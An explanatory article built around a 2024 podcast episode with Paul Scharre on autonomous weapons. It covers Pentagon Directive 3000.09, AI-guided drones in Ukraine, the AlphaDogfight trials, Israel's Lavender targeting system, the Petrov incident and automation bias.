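# Paul Scharre on Your Undivided Attention: "War is a Laboratory for AI" (2024)

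## What is the episode about, and who is Paul Scharre?

*War is a Laboratory for AI with Paul Scharre* (2024) is episode 89 of *Your Undivided Attention*, the Center for Humane Technology's podcast about the effects of technology on society. The Center, an American non-profit, released the 59-minute episode on 23 May 2024. The hosts, Tristan Harris and Daniel Barcay, talk with Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the Pentagon group behind the first American policy on autonomous weapons. Once activated, these weapons select and attack targets without further action by a person. The title refers to the Center's claim that battlefields such as those in Ukraine and Gaza have become "laboratories" for AI weapons and drones.

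In its episode description, the Center for Humane Technology asks what these weapons mean for the future of war, what safeguards could contain them, and whether the "runaway trend toward autonomous warfare" is inevitable or nations will choose another path. The show notes list an article Scharre wrote for *Foreign Affairs* after a trip to the front in Ukraine; a BBC documentary about Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a nuclear missile warning to be false; film of the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which an AI pilot beat a human pilot in simulated combat; and an investigation of Lavender, an AI targeting system that the Israeli military used in Gaza. The description and notes don't include Scharre's answers, but he has written and spoken about all of these questions at length elsewhere, including in a clause-by-clause commentary on the Pentagon's policy.

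Scharre came to the subject as a soldier, with tours in Iraq and Afghanistan. He then worked at the Pentagon, where he led the drafting of Directive 3000.09, the 2012 policy, and later joined the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. He was its executive vice president by the time of its September 2026 interview, *Iran, Ukraine, and the Future of War*.

His first book, *Army of None* (2018), describes the spread of autonomy in weapons around the world and argues for keeping human judgment in decisions to kill. In it, he recalls a girl of five or six who circled his sniper team on a mountainside in Afghanistan while herding goats. The soldiers worked out that she was scouting for the Taliban. Scharre believes the law of war would have allowed them to shoot her, but none of them considered it, and he asks what a machine that followed only the law would have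 done. In a Council on Foreign Relations podcast, he also compared autonomous weapons to self-driving cars, which may one day reduce road deaths, and acknowledged that machines might reduce accidents in war too.

*Four Battlegrounds* (2023) is more about states than weapons. Scharre treats AI as a source of national power and says countries compete over four things: data, computing power, talent, and the institutions that put the other three to use. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Artificial Intelligence and Great Power Competition*, he listed the United States, China and Europe as the main centres of AI power, with the US ahead and China, on many measures, perhaps on track to overtake it within a decade. *Four Battlegrounds* is in slight tension with his earlier book, because it gives many reasons why a government might fear being the one to show the restraint that the earlier book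 may lead readers to want.

### One drone, several kinds of weapon

The Center's description mentions both weapons with "increasing levels of autonomy" and "fully autonomous weapons" in a single sentence, and much of the debate is about where the first kind becomes the second. Discussions usually start with the Pentagon's definitions, which can be illustrated with a small drone that carries an explosive charge for destroying tanks.

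Suppose a pilot watches the drone's video, picks out one tank and locks on, and software then steers the drone over the last stretch (terminal guidance). The drone is a semi-autonomous weapon because it attacks only the individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Now suppose the crew sends the same drone into a valley with instructions to hit any T-72 it finds there. It is now an autonomous weapon because the drone selects which tank to attack, even though a person chose the model of tank, the valley and the hour.

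The second case was unclear for ten years because the Pentagon had not explained whether a "specific target group" could include, for example, "all the T-72s in this valley". In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023), his commentary on the revised directive, Scharre calls the new answer the most significant clarification in the text. A particular formation of tanks counts as a specific group, but a type of tank does not. This fits his plain-language explanation, summarized by The Cove, an Australian Army website, that someone who fires a homing missile generally has a target in mind, whereas an autonomous weapon would be launched with parameters and select its own targets.

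People also describe these weapons by where the human stands in relation to the "loop" of finding, choosing and attacking a target. With a human *in* the loop, the drone finds a tank, sends back a picture and waits for approval. With a human *on* the loop, it reports that it is about to attack and goes ahead unless the operator stops it. With the human *out* of the loop, nobody can approve or stop the attack in time, perhaps because the enemy is jamming the radio link or events are moving too fast. These positions do not exactly match the Pentagon's categories. Under the directive, a drone with a human on the loop is already an "operator-supervised" autonomous weapon, even though the operator can abort the attack. Jamming can also move the human from on the loop to out of it in mid-flight, without any change to the drone.

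You can't always tell which category a weapon belongs to by examining the weapon itself, because the answer can also depend on how it is used. "Fire and forget" weapons, for example, have a seeker that switches on only near the target. Suppose a crew spots a lone tank, launches a drone towards it and loses contact. The Pentagon still counts the drone as semi-autonomous if the crew's procedures make it likely that this tank will be the only one in view when the seeker switches on. If the crew launches the same drone, with the same software, towards a road full of unidentified vehicles, it no longer qualifies on those grounds.

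### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Defense Department issued the directive in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. In an article for War on the Rocks, a former member of the office that revised it calls the original the world's first policy on autonomous weapon systems. The directive's central rule is that weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about when to use force. The revision kept that wording, and Scharre says changing it would have been very significant because American diplomats have built their position at the United Nations around it.

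The rule does not require anyone to approve each attack. A commander who studies the valley, concludes that only enemy tanks are in it and sends the drone has exercised judgment, and whether the level of judgment was "appropriate" depends on the circumstances. Critics who find this too loose often prefer the phrase "meaningful human control", but a writer in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) calls "meaningful" overly vague and far too contentious, and suggests "mindful" instead. That change seems unlikely to settle an argument about the drone in the valley.

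The Pentagon has to test these weapons under realistic conditions, against an adversary who adapts, until the results give "sufficient confidence" that they work as expected (the 2012 text had "ensure", which Scharre reads as the stricter demand). A weapon must complete its attack within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must break off or request new instructions. The area limit is new, and Scharre concludes from it that the department cannot field autonomous weapons without limits on time and area. The stated aim is to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while the weapon still does its job.

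Autonomous weapons then go through two senior reviews. Before formal development, three officials have to approve the weapon: the under secretaries of defense for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before fielding, it needs a second approval, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. The reviewers look at the test plans and results, the legal review, the protection against hacking and the risk to anything that isn't a target. A substantial change to the weapon's algorithms, targets or operating environment requires a new review.

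Not every version of the drone has to go through this:

| What the drone does | Category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Homes in on one tank that a pilot has picked | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Finds tanks and asks an operator to choose | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Hunts any T-72 in the valley, and an operator can abort | Autonomous, operator-supervised | Yes |
| Hunts any T-72 in the valley with nobody able to abort | Autonomous | Yes |
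| Guards a staffed base against a massed drone attack, and an operator can abort | Autonomous, operator-supervised | No |

The exemption in the last row exists for weapons such as the Navy's Aegis system, which may have to stop more missiles than a crew could handle one at a time. It covers only attacks on equipment, so a supervised weapon that selected people as targets would need the review. The 2012 version, which Scharre's group drafted, also required troops to be at the same place as the weapon so that someone could physically shut it down. The revision dropped this condition and lets the military mount supervised defensive weapons on uncrewed vehicles without special approval.

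As an analysis in Lawfare explains, the directive only determines when a system needs extra scrutiny, and neither prohibits nor permits any particular type of weapon. The former official in War on the Rocks recalls that both sides misread it. Advocacy groups suspected the Pentagon of stockpiling killer robots, while many in the Pentagon believed that such weapons were forbidden. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review "in cases of urgent military need", and since 2023 any one of the reviewing officials can request a waiver without the others' agreement.

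It is hard to judge how much the review restrains anybody. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it, so as far as the public knew, the procedure was untried. Either no programme in the first seven years had combined enough autonomy with enough lethality, or officials had waived the requirement for those that did.

On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the secretary of defense to update the directive again within 90 days and to review it every year after that, according to Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande's *Defining Autonomy*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank. The deadline fell at the beginning of September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it.

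### Why the definition is still in dispute

The argument over how to define autonomous weapons is older than most of the weapons in Ukraine. Ahead of a UN meeting in 2015, Scharre complained in CNAS's *Before Anyone Bans Killer Robots, We Have to Define What They Are* (2015) that campaigners wanted to ban killer robots when "nobody is sure what that is". He had just co-written a report on the problem with Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who later served as a deputy assistant secretary of defense. Horowitz returned to it in October 2026 with Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon adviser. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, they write that people use the same few terms for anything from a cruise missile that can fly without GPS to a Terminator that decides whom to kill. Diplomats have made only slightly more progress. The UN's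 group of governmental experts adopted its latest report on 4 September 2026, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), and its members agreed on a way to characterise such weapons, which Horowitz and Kahn distinguish from a definition.

The standard definition of autonomous weapons covers more than the weapons that cause alarm. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), an article on the law of armed conflict, finds versions of the same wording in the work of the Pentagon, the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch, and notes that it includes mundane systems that have been around for decades. Horowitz and Kahn give two examples that the Pentagon fielded in the 1980s, the Patriot missile system and a shipborne gun system, both able to detect and fire at incoming threats faster than any human. The definition includes even a gun that protects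 a ship from missiles, which people who want to outlaw autonomous weapons presumably don't mean to ban.

They propose asking how autonomous a weapon is, rather than whether it is autonomous, meaning how much discretion it has in selecting and attacking targets. This seems right as a description, since the fire-and-forget drone's discretion depends on where and how the crew uses it as well as on its software. It is less useful to a lawyer, because a rule has to either apply or not, so somebody still has to draw a line across the spectrum. The Pentagon did this when it decided that a formation of tanks is a specific group but a model of tank is not.

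Horowitz and Kahn trace part of the 2026 public dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, to a loose term. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used the phrase "fully autonomous weapons", which does not match the Pentagon's term, "autonomous weapon systems". In ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Horowitz said that Amodei's phrase does everybody a disservice "because nobody knows what they mean". He did not dispute the company's substantive point that large language models are the wrong technology for such weapons, and added that the Pentagon was not using them that way or talking about doing so.

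The liveliest disagreement now is about software used at headquarters. Horowitz and Kahn distinguish between deciding to start a military operation, choosing targets during it, and using a weapon against them. They argue that AI systems that recommend targets are not weapons because they work at the second stage, where humans decide whether to proceed. Bondar and Mande want a broader definition. In their CSIS paper, they argue that the Pentagon's test has always been about function, that software which picks a target and assigns a drone to it is selecting and engaging in exactly the directive's sense, and that it "will soon do so without a human operator in the loop". Noah Tan appears to want smaller changes to the text, judging by the title of *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul, They Need an Update* (2026).

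Part of the disagreement is about timing. As long as a person really chooses each target, software that only makes recommendations falls outside both definitions. If software chooses alone, the 2023 text already provides a basis for review, because it defines an operator as a person. Scharre noted beside that entry, "No need to worry about bots controlling bots!" A tank picked by software alone is not a target "selected by an operator", so the drone that goes after it would seem to lose its semi-autonomous status and need the senior review. But the Pentagon would then be reviewing the drone, while the program that picked the tank, and that might be directing a thousand other drones, could escape review because it is not a weapon. Bondar and Mande's wording would close that gap.

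## Why would an army let a weapon choose its own targets?

The most immediate reason is that pilots lose contact with their drones. In Ukraine, the pilot of a small first-person-view (FPV) drone watches its video feed and steers it by hand into the target. Jamming floods the radio link with noise, so the pilot can no longer see or steer. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes portable Russian jammers that protect valuable equipment within a radius of roughly 200 to 300 metres. A drone can therefore fly for kilometres and lose contact with its pilot just before impact. Hills and buildings also block the signal, and Ukrainian jammers frequently interfere with Ukrainian drones. Operators told CSIS that most missions with cheap FPV drones have a success rate of only 10 to 15 percent, and that even highly skilled pilots typically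 reach 30 to 50 percent.

Terminal guidance gets around the jammer because the pilot locks onto the tank while the picture is still good. The software then follows it from one video frame to the next, so if the link fails 250 metres out, the drone keeps flying toward the tank. The Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* compares this to a camera's focus tracking. Simple versions track a patch of pixels and can lose a vehicle that drives into shadow, while newer ones recognize the vehicle. One Ukrainian company, the Fourth Law, sells a terminal guidance module for about $70.

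CSIS puts the success rate with this kind of guidance at 70 to 80 percent, so a unit can often use one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. These numbers come from interviews with soldiers and manufacturers, not from controlled comparisons. The Fourth Law's founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, reports a similar increase, from 20 to 80 percent, in one brigade that uses his products. He has a commercial interest in the figure, but armies have bought the technology as if something like it were true. According to Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, large-scale use began in 2025 on short-range drones and in the spring of 2026 on mid-range drones, which hit supply convoys far behind the front.

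A person still picks the tank. But another Ukrainian company, ZIR System, makes a module the size of a bar of soap that detects infantry, trucks and tanks by itself from about a kilometre away. According to CSIS, the company is working towards drones that can find and attack targets in areas with no radio link. The camera, the chip and much of the software can stay the same, and the main difference is whether a pilot has to choose the target. This is why Scharre (2024), in *The Perilous Coming Age of AI Warfare*, calls the move to full autonomy "a small technical step—but a consequential moral, legal, and ethical one".

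Scharre wrote this *Foreign Affairs* article after his trip to the front, but it contains no scenes from there. He reports that both armies were jamming drones and locating their pilots on the ground to attack them. Killing the pilot makes a remotely controlled drone useless, but to stop an autonomous drone, the enemy has to find and destroy the drone itself. In early 2024, he described the drones in use as remotely controlled, with the possible exception of the Scout, whose Ukrainian maker, Saker, claimed it had carried out autonomous attacks on a small scale. Scharre notes that nobody had independently verified this claim, yet in the next paragraph he cites "the deployment of Saker's drone" as evidence that time to regulate is running out, which an unverified company claim can't really support.

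Armies also run short of pilots. In an interview with 80,000 Hours in late 2025, Scharre said that 10,000 remotely controlled drones need 10,000 people to fly them, while one person could launch a hundred autonomous ones. This matters a great deal to Ukraine because Russia outnumbers it by about three to one.

### Is the war a laboratory?

Some of this fits the episode's title, "War is a Laboratory for AI." Skydio, an American drone maker, arrived in Ukraine with a model designed around Pentagon requirements from the early 2010s, when jamming was a minor concern. The drone used fixed radio frequencies, and Russian jammers defeated it. Skydio's staff visited Ukraine more than 30 times between 2022 and 2024, and the company's next model could resist jamming and navigate without GPS. Skydio has shipped about a thousand drones to Ukraine, according to CSIS.

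Ukraine's military authorities also select useful combat data and let companies train AI models on it in a protected environment. Enemy decoys and new camouflage expose weaknesses in recognition software, which engineers then retrain. By Euromaidan Press's rough chronology, jamming systems spread in 2023, Russia introduced drones controlled through fibre-optic cables in 2024 to bypass them, and by 2025 both sides were racing to build autonomous drones. Engineers can copy a captured drone's hardware within weeks, so Ukrainian firms encrypt the software.

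The war in Ukraine is a poor laboratory, though, because the software, the pilots' skill and the enemy's jammers all change together. That makes it hard to tell how much of any improvement in the hit rate comes from the software. Companies with products to sell also decide which results to publicize. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told the Kyiv Independent that she suspects marketing is behind much of the talk about AI in Ukrainian drones.

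The results may not carry over to another war either. Skydio's first model was suited to places like Iraq and Afghanistan, and a drone tuned to Russian jammers and Ukrainian fields could perform poorly elsewhere. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that an army at war can test a weapon against its actual enemy, but one preparing in peacetime should expect its systems to do worse once the fighting starts.

A laboratory is supposed to protect the people in it, but Ukrainian air defence officials say that Russia has been testing autonomous drones on petrol stations and military recruitment centres in the city of Zaporizhzhia.

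### Speed, and what AlphaDogfight showed

An army might do without a pilot because of jamming, even if the pilot is better than the software. Another reason is that the pilot is slower. The show notes illustrate this difference in speed with film of the AlphaDogfight Trials, which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held in August 2020.

Eight teams spent less than a year building AI programs to fly a simulated F-16 in close combat, according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020). Over three days, the programs fought test opponents from Johns Hopkins University and then each other. The winner, built by Heron Systems, a small Maryland company, then fought an experienced F-16 pilot with the call sign "Banger" in five simulated duels using only guns. The AI won all five. Banger survived longer each round but never hit his opponent, according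 to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial*.

Speed was only part of the AI's advantage. The simulator gave it perfect information about the position and motion of both aircraft, and one of the event's hosts said in Aviation Today (2020) that this never happens in actual combat. The AI was also not bound by the safety rules that shape a pilot's habits, such as not passing within 500 feet of another aircraft. Colonel Daniel Javorsek, who ran the programme, warned that simulation is "doomed to succeed", and The Next Web (2020) reports his concern that the AI might have exploited some quirk of the simulator.

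Tests in real aircraft have since answered part of this. AI programs began flying the X-62A, a heavily modified F-16, in late 2022, and DARPA (2023) reported some differences from the simulated results but no major problems. Before the AI flew dogfights against human pilots in ordinary F-16s in September 2023, engineers had to add limits so that it wouldn't break the aircraft, a risk their simulations had not covered. The safety pilots on board never had to take over, but the Air Force classified the results, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. Fortune (2024) reported that some versions were beating human pilots by May 2024.

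The AI no longer needs perfect information. In *Skunk Works Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026), the manufacturer Lockheed Martin announced 27 AI-flown intercepts of a real jet over eight flights, using target data from an onboard infrared sensor, but didn't give the number of failed attempts. The Air Force has also begun testing AI control of a standard F-16 while a pilot monitors it, although the programme's manager acknowledged in DARPA (2026) that "many hard questions remain" about how such AI would perform in war and whether pilots could trust it.

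These tests are good evidence that software can outfly people, but weak evidence for letting it choose targets, because the organizers had already decided which aircraft was the enemy.

### From faster weapons to a flash war

Scharre worries more about what happens when both sides speed up. Suppose one army uses AI to cut the time between spotting a missile launcher and striking it from hours to minutes. Its commanders could in principle use the extra time to think, but Scharre argues in *Foreign Affairs* that in practice the other side will feel forced to automate too, which removes the extra time and pushes the first army to go faster still. This can happen even if neither side trusts its machines. He likes to quote Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, who asked how the US would respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" that made bad decisions but made them faster.

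This could end in a flash war, in which automated systems fight each other and the fighting escalates before people can stop it. The comparison is with stock market "flash crashes", sudden collapses in price produced by trading programs reacting to each other within milliseconds. Exchanges can suspend trading when prices swing too violently, but nobody can suspend a war in the same way. Scharre's article gives a small example of how a flash war might start. In 2019 Iran shot down an American Global Hawk surveillance drone. People controlled the drone, so people decided how to respond, whereas an autonomous drone with instructions to fire back would have done so.

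Scharre credits the broader idea of a "battlefield singularity" to Chen Hanghui, a Chinese military scholar. It is the point at which combat as a whole moves too fast for humans to make the decisions, and commanders have to leave even the planning of campaigns to machines. A flash war could break out long before then, since a few automated systems in the wrong place are enough to start one.

The stock market comparison is weaker because weapons have to travel, as Scharre accepts. He told 80,000 Hours that a missile exchange might still take several hours and a ground invasion days or weeks. He said he expects people to lose control much sooner in cyberspace, where attacks don't have to cross physical distance. He also said there are no real historical examples of accidental wars, though there are plenty of miscalculations.

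The war in Ukraine also complicates the argument. Drones there have made it much quicker to find and hit a target, but this has slowed the war, because neither side can gather forces for an attack without being seen, and the front hardly moves. This doesn't refute Scharre, since people still fly most of those drones. He also worries mainly about a standoff like the Cuban Missile Crisis, in which a machine's mistake could start the fighting, rather than about a war already in its fifth year.

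In the same interview, he estimated that isolated uses of autonomous weapons would come within five to ten years, wider use in perhaps 15 to 20, and something like a battlefield singularity in 30 or 40.

### The attacks near Bakhmut and in Zaporizhzhia

The first of those dates has already arrived, if two reports from 2026 are right. In June, New Scientist described a Ukrainian test near Bakhmut about two years earlier. According to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), a team sent ten quadcopters towards the front line with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and the drones killed two Russian soldiers. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) adds that the drones switched to what the report called "Terminator mode", cut their communications link, and then searched for targets with onboard AI.

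The claim comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker. Kyiv hasn't confirmed it, and Ukraine's rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting in the final stage of an attack. Outsiders can do little to check the story. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) points out that when drones fly without a link to an operator, it can be impossible to establish afterwards what they saw or targeted. The best reason to believe the account is that Kokhanovskyy describes only a single test, even though claiming the weapon was in regular use would have promoted it better.

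More physical evidence supports the second report. On 6 July 2026, a small Russian Molniya drone crashed into a wall near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men. Kramer (2026) reports in the New York Times investigation *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that Russian operators had programmed the drone to fly to that station. According to the Ukrainian experts and officers he interviewed, its software then chose the exact target, most likely the propane tanks.

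They inferred this from several things. The drone had a camera but no antenna for contact with a pilot. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarizes the investigation, notes that it flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. It carried an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a minicomputer that costs a few hundred dollars. The Russians had not encrypted the computer, so investigators could see the stored terrain images that helped the drone stay on course, and code that showed which kinds of object it was trained to recognize and attack.

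The main evidence that points to software choosing what to hit is the list of target types in the drone's code. The missing antenna rules out a pilot on the radio, but a drone on a fibre-optic cable or flying to preset coordinates doesn't need a radio either. The minicomputer and the terrain images could be there only for navigation. The public has only the word of Ukrainian officials for what the code contained. The officials did show reporters the wreckage of two other drones from the trials, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers were its own. Bondar called the module "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. All of this makes the officials' account likely, though Ukraine is a party to the war.

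It is less clear that the Pentagon would call this drone autonomous. Its operators had picked one petrol station, and the propane tanks there look more like a "specific target group" than a type of target. The Bakhmut drones, which were sent to attack whatever they found, fit the definition of an autonomous weapon much better, but the evidence for them is much weaker. The software in Zaporizhzhia probably didn't choose the three victims, since the drone seems to have been aiming at a propane tank when it hit a wall.

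More attempts are under way on both sides. Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently Ukraine's defence minister, said his country was testing AI that selects its own targets in Russian-occupied Crimea, with no reported deaths so far. In September 2026, DroneXL reported that Anthropic had found that a freelance Russian team had used its coding tool to build software that lets drone swarms pick targets, including people, without anyone being able to veto the choice.

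### Why people still fly most drones

These cases are rare among millions of drones. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with any kind of AI feature, about half a percent of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. *Every War Is Now a Drone War* (Bateman and Feldstein, January 2026) still described a war in which one pilot generally flies one drone. The share of drones with AI has grown quickly since, as Axe's reporting shows, but mostly in terminal guidance.

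A drone that chooses its own targets is most useful where it has no link to a data centre, so it has to do all its computing on board. A cheap drone can carry only a small computer and usually has a poor camera. Bondar told the Kyiv Independent that such a drone's software can tell a tank from a person, but that nobody had worked out how to tell a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian. On a front line where both armies use similar vehicles and civilians live nearby, choosing a target mostly means making these distinctions. The Kyiv Independent sees no chance that Ukraine will soon let its long-range drones choose targets, because they spend so much time over Russian cities.

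Azhnyuk, who would like to see full autonomy, says it is already feasible in one-off demonstrations but that "massive deployment" is a different challenge. A developer for Ukraine's National Guard told Euromaidan Press that both sides had the capability but did not use it widely, and that he expected its use to grow within 18 months.

Scharre's forecast therefore looks right about scale but too slow about timing. If Kokhanovskyy is telling the truth, the first isolated use had already happened more than a year before Scharre predicted that one would come within five to ten years. That is weak evidence about the battlefield singularity, which depends on whole armies changing how they fight. Scharre thinks the main obstacle to that change is military habit and bureaucracy, not technology. But he added that AI in general keeps arriving sooner than he expects, including things he had expected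 in 2040.

Terminal guidance has also weakened jamming as a reason to let weapons choose their own targets. If a $70 module already gets most drones through the last few hundred metres, letting the software find the target as well can't raise the hit rate by much. It would mainly reduce the number of pilots needed. Azhnyuk talks about multiplying Ukraine's drone force "by a factor of 100", and for an outnumbered army that may be a stronger reason than jamming was.

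## Does human approval keep people in control of AI targeting?

The drones near Bakhmut reportedly found and attacked people without human approval. In Gaza, the Israeli military used AI at an earlier stage. Lavender, the AI targeting system in the episode's show notes, reportedly proposed people to kill, and officers then decided whether to bomb them. A human was involved in every strike, but how much control the officers had depends on what they did between receiving a name and ordering a strike.

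Much of what the public knows about this comes from +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’*, an investigation that the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published in April 2024. His sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and used AI to generate targets. Fortune (2024) cautioned that nobody had verified their accounts. +972 shared those accounts with the Guardian, which published a similar report at the same time, so the two reports are not independent.

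### How a name became a strike

According to +972 Magazine, the military trained Lavender on data about known members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The software then looked for similar traits, such as belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones often, in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million people. It gave almost everyone a rating from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Officers decided how high a rating made someone a target, and they changed this threshold during the war, so the number of targets kept changing. It peaked at about 37,000.

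About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of the names by hand. Ynetnews reports that they found Lavender 90 percent accurate and that the army then approved its extensive use. From then on, officers did not have to examine why the software had picked someone. One of them told +972 that he spent about 20 seconds on each name, just to make sure the target was male.

A second program, "Where's Daddy?", tracked the marked men and alerted officers when one entered his family home, often at night. The air force then bombed the house. In the first weeks of the war, the army reportedly allowed 15 to 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, and on several occasions more than 100 for a senior commander. It often used unguided bombs on junior militants. One source, quoted by SiliconANGLE (2024), explained, "You don't want to waste expensive bombs on unimportant people."

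The Israeli military (IDF) told the Guardian that it uses no AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not "a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". It said analysts must examine each target independently and commanders assess the expected harm to civilians for each strike. UPI (2024) found it unclear what distinction the military's spokesman meant to draw by calling Lavender a "mere database".

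Only the denial about prediction directly contradicts the officers' description of the software. Much of the rest of the statement covers what the military's rules require, while the officers described what people did in the first weeks of the war, so both could be true. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) also finds the two accounts partly consistent and notes that the military doesn't appear to deny using digital tools to produce targets on a large scale.

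Later reporting has supported the officers' accounts of civilian deaths. In December 2024 the New York Times, which had interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, described an order from the first day of the war that let officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a single strike. The 20-second figure, however, comes from one officer's description of his own habits.

### What the numbers imply

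If Lavender was wrong about 10 percent of 37,000 people, it wrongly marked about 3,700. The sample was too small for an exact figure. A sample of 300 names, for example, would have a margin of error of three or four percentage points, or a range of roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people. The error rate would probably also rise whenever officers lowered the threshold, because they would be adding less certain identifications.

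These figures are not death counts, since the army did not bomb everyone on the list. They also leave out some mistakes. For example, Lavender could correctly flag a man whose phone someone else was carrying by then. Human Rights Watch (2024) questions whether phone location data is accurate enough for strikes at all.

At 20 seconds a name, an officer could review 180 people in an hour, about 18 of them marked by mistake. Ten officers could finish the full list, about 206 hours of work, in three working days. At half an hour a name, they would need most of a year. But what officers check matters more than how long they take. Confirming that a target is male can catch a woman whom the software marked by mistake, but not a man who isn't a militant.

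Even if Lavender had made no mistakes, the reported limit on civilian deaths would have allowed 100 strikes on junior militants to kill 1,500 to 2,000 civilians. Correcting the software would have spared about ten wrongly marked men and the people around them. The limit was a maximum, not an average, but it allowed far more deaths than the software's errors did. People set that limit, and they also decided to bomb the men at home and to use unguided bombs.

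The software still mattered, because those rules could do much less damage with a short list of targets. In Israel's earlier wars, according to the Guardian report reproduced in the AI Incident Database, officers discussed whether a person was a legitimate target, and a legal adviser then signed off on the decision. The time this took limited how many people the army could target. In a 2021 book quoted by +972, the commander of Israel's signals intelligence unit complained of a "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets, though approval is supposed to limit targeting in this way.

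### Petrov's five missiles

The show notes include a case in which a human check worked. One night in September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker outside Moscow when the Soviet early-warning system reported an American missile launch, and then four more. As Scharre told the story to 80,000 Hours, Petrov knew the warning satellites were new and didn't entirely trust them. He also thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. He called the radar operators, who saw nothing. Petrov later put the odds of a real attack at 50/50, but at the time he told his superiors that the system was malfunctioning. The satellites had detected sunlight glinting off clouds.

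Scharre argues that an automated system would have done whatever it was programmed to do. Petrov could question whether to trust the warning system and whether the attack made sense, and he understood how many people would die if he was wrong. Scharre's story of the girl with the goats in Afghanistan makes a similar point, because his team recognized something that the law of war, as he understood it, left out.

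Scharre expects AI to become better than people at telling whether a man in a dark alley is holding a rifle or a rake. Judging whether a man with a rifle is an enemy is harder, because in some places civilians carry rifles to protect themselves from bandits. Scharre also wants people to bear some of the moral weight of killing, although he has friends who still suffer from what they went through in Iraq and Afghanistan. He asks what war would become if "no one slept uneasy at night".

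His interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, objected that modern language models might know enough about nuclear strategy and the stakes to reason as Petrov did. "They might, maybe," Scharre replied, but he doubted that they would do so reliably, because nobody has data from a real surprise nuclear attack to train or test them on. This is a good answer for nuclear warnings but a weaker one for AI targeting, because an army can at least try to find out after a strike whom it hit.

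Petrov also had advantages over the officers who used Lavender. He had minutes to decide instead of 20 seconds, he could get a second opinion from the radar operators, and he had reasons to distrust the system. The officers had an official accuracy figure of 90 percent, and one told the Guardian that their superiors were always pressing for more targets. In their place, Petrov might well have approved most of the names.

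### People also shoot the wrong people

Petrov's story is famous partly because he was right. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009, some 20 hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all pointed to the same enemy position. He authorized his men to fire, but it was the wrong position, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos still opposes letting machines make such decisions, though he thinks software that flagged contradictions in the evidence might have changed the outcome.

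Other human mistakes have been far worse. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. O'Connor (2026) recounts in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that investigators blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel. Scharre accepts that there is a "super strong argument" for AI here, because people kill so many civilians through war crimes, accidents and imprecise weapons.

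Unlike Ramos, Petrov had a source of information that conflicted with the others. This suggests that human approval is most useful when the person can get information the machine lacks. Scharre proposes using AI to help find such information. During a nuclear alert, officers could consult a system trained to argue that the alarm is false, and it might suggest checking for a training tape or a faulty sensor.

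### Automation bias

Human approval gives people less control than it appears to because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Scharre's example is Tesla's Autopilot. Early users saw that the car stayed in its lane and assumed it drove safely in general, and some died when it drove into concrete barriers or parked vehicles.

Horowitz and Kahn studied automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated systems, in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task with a national security setting, and some received advice from an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. The participants were ordinary adults and no lives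 were at stake, so the study can't show how often officers rely too much on AI.

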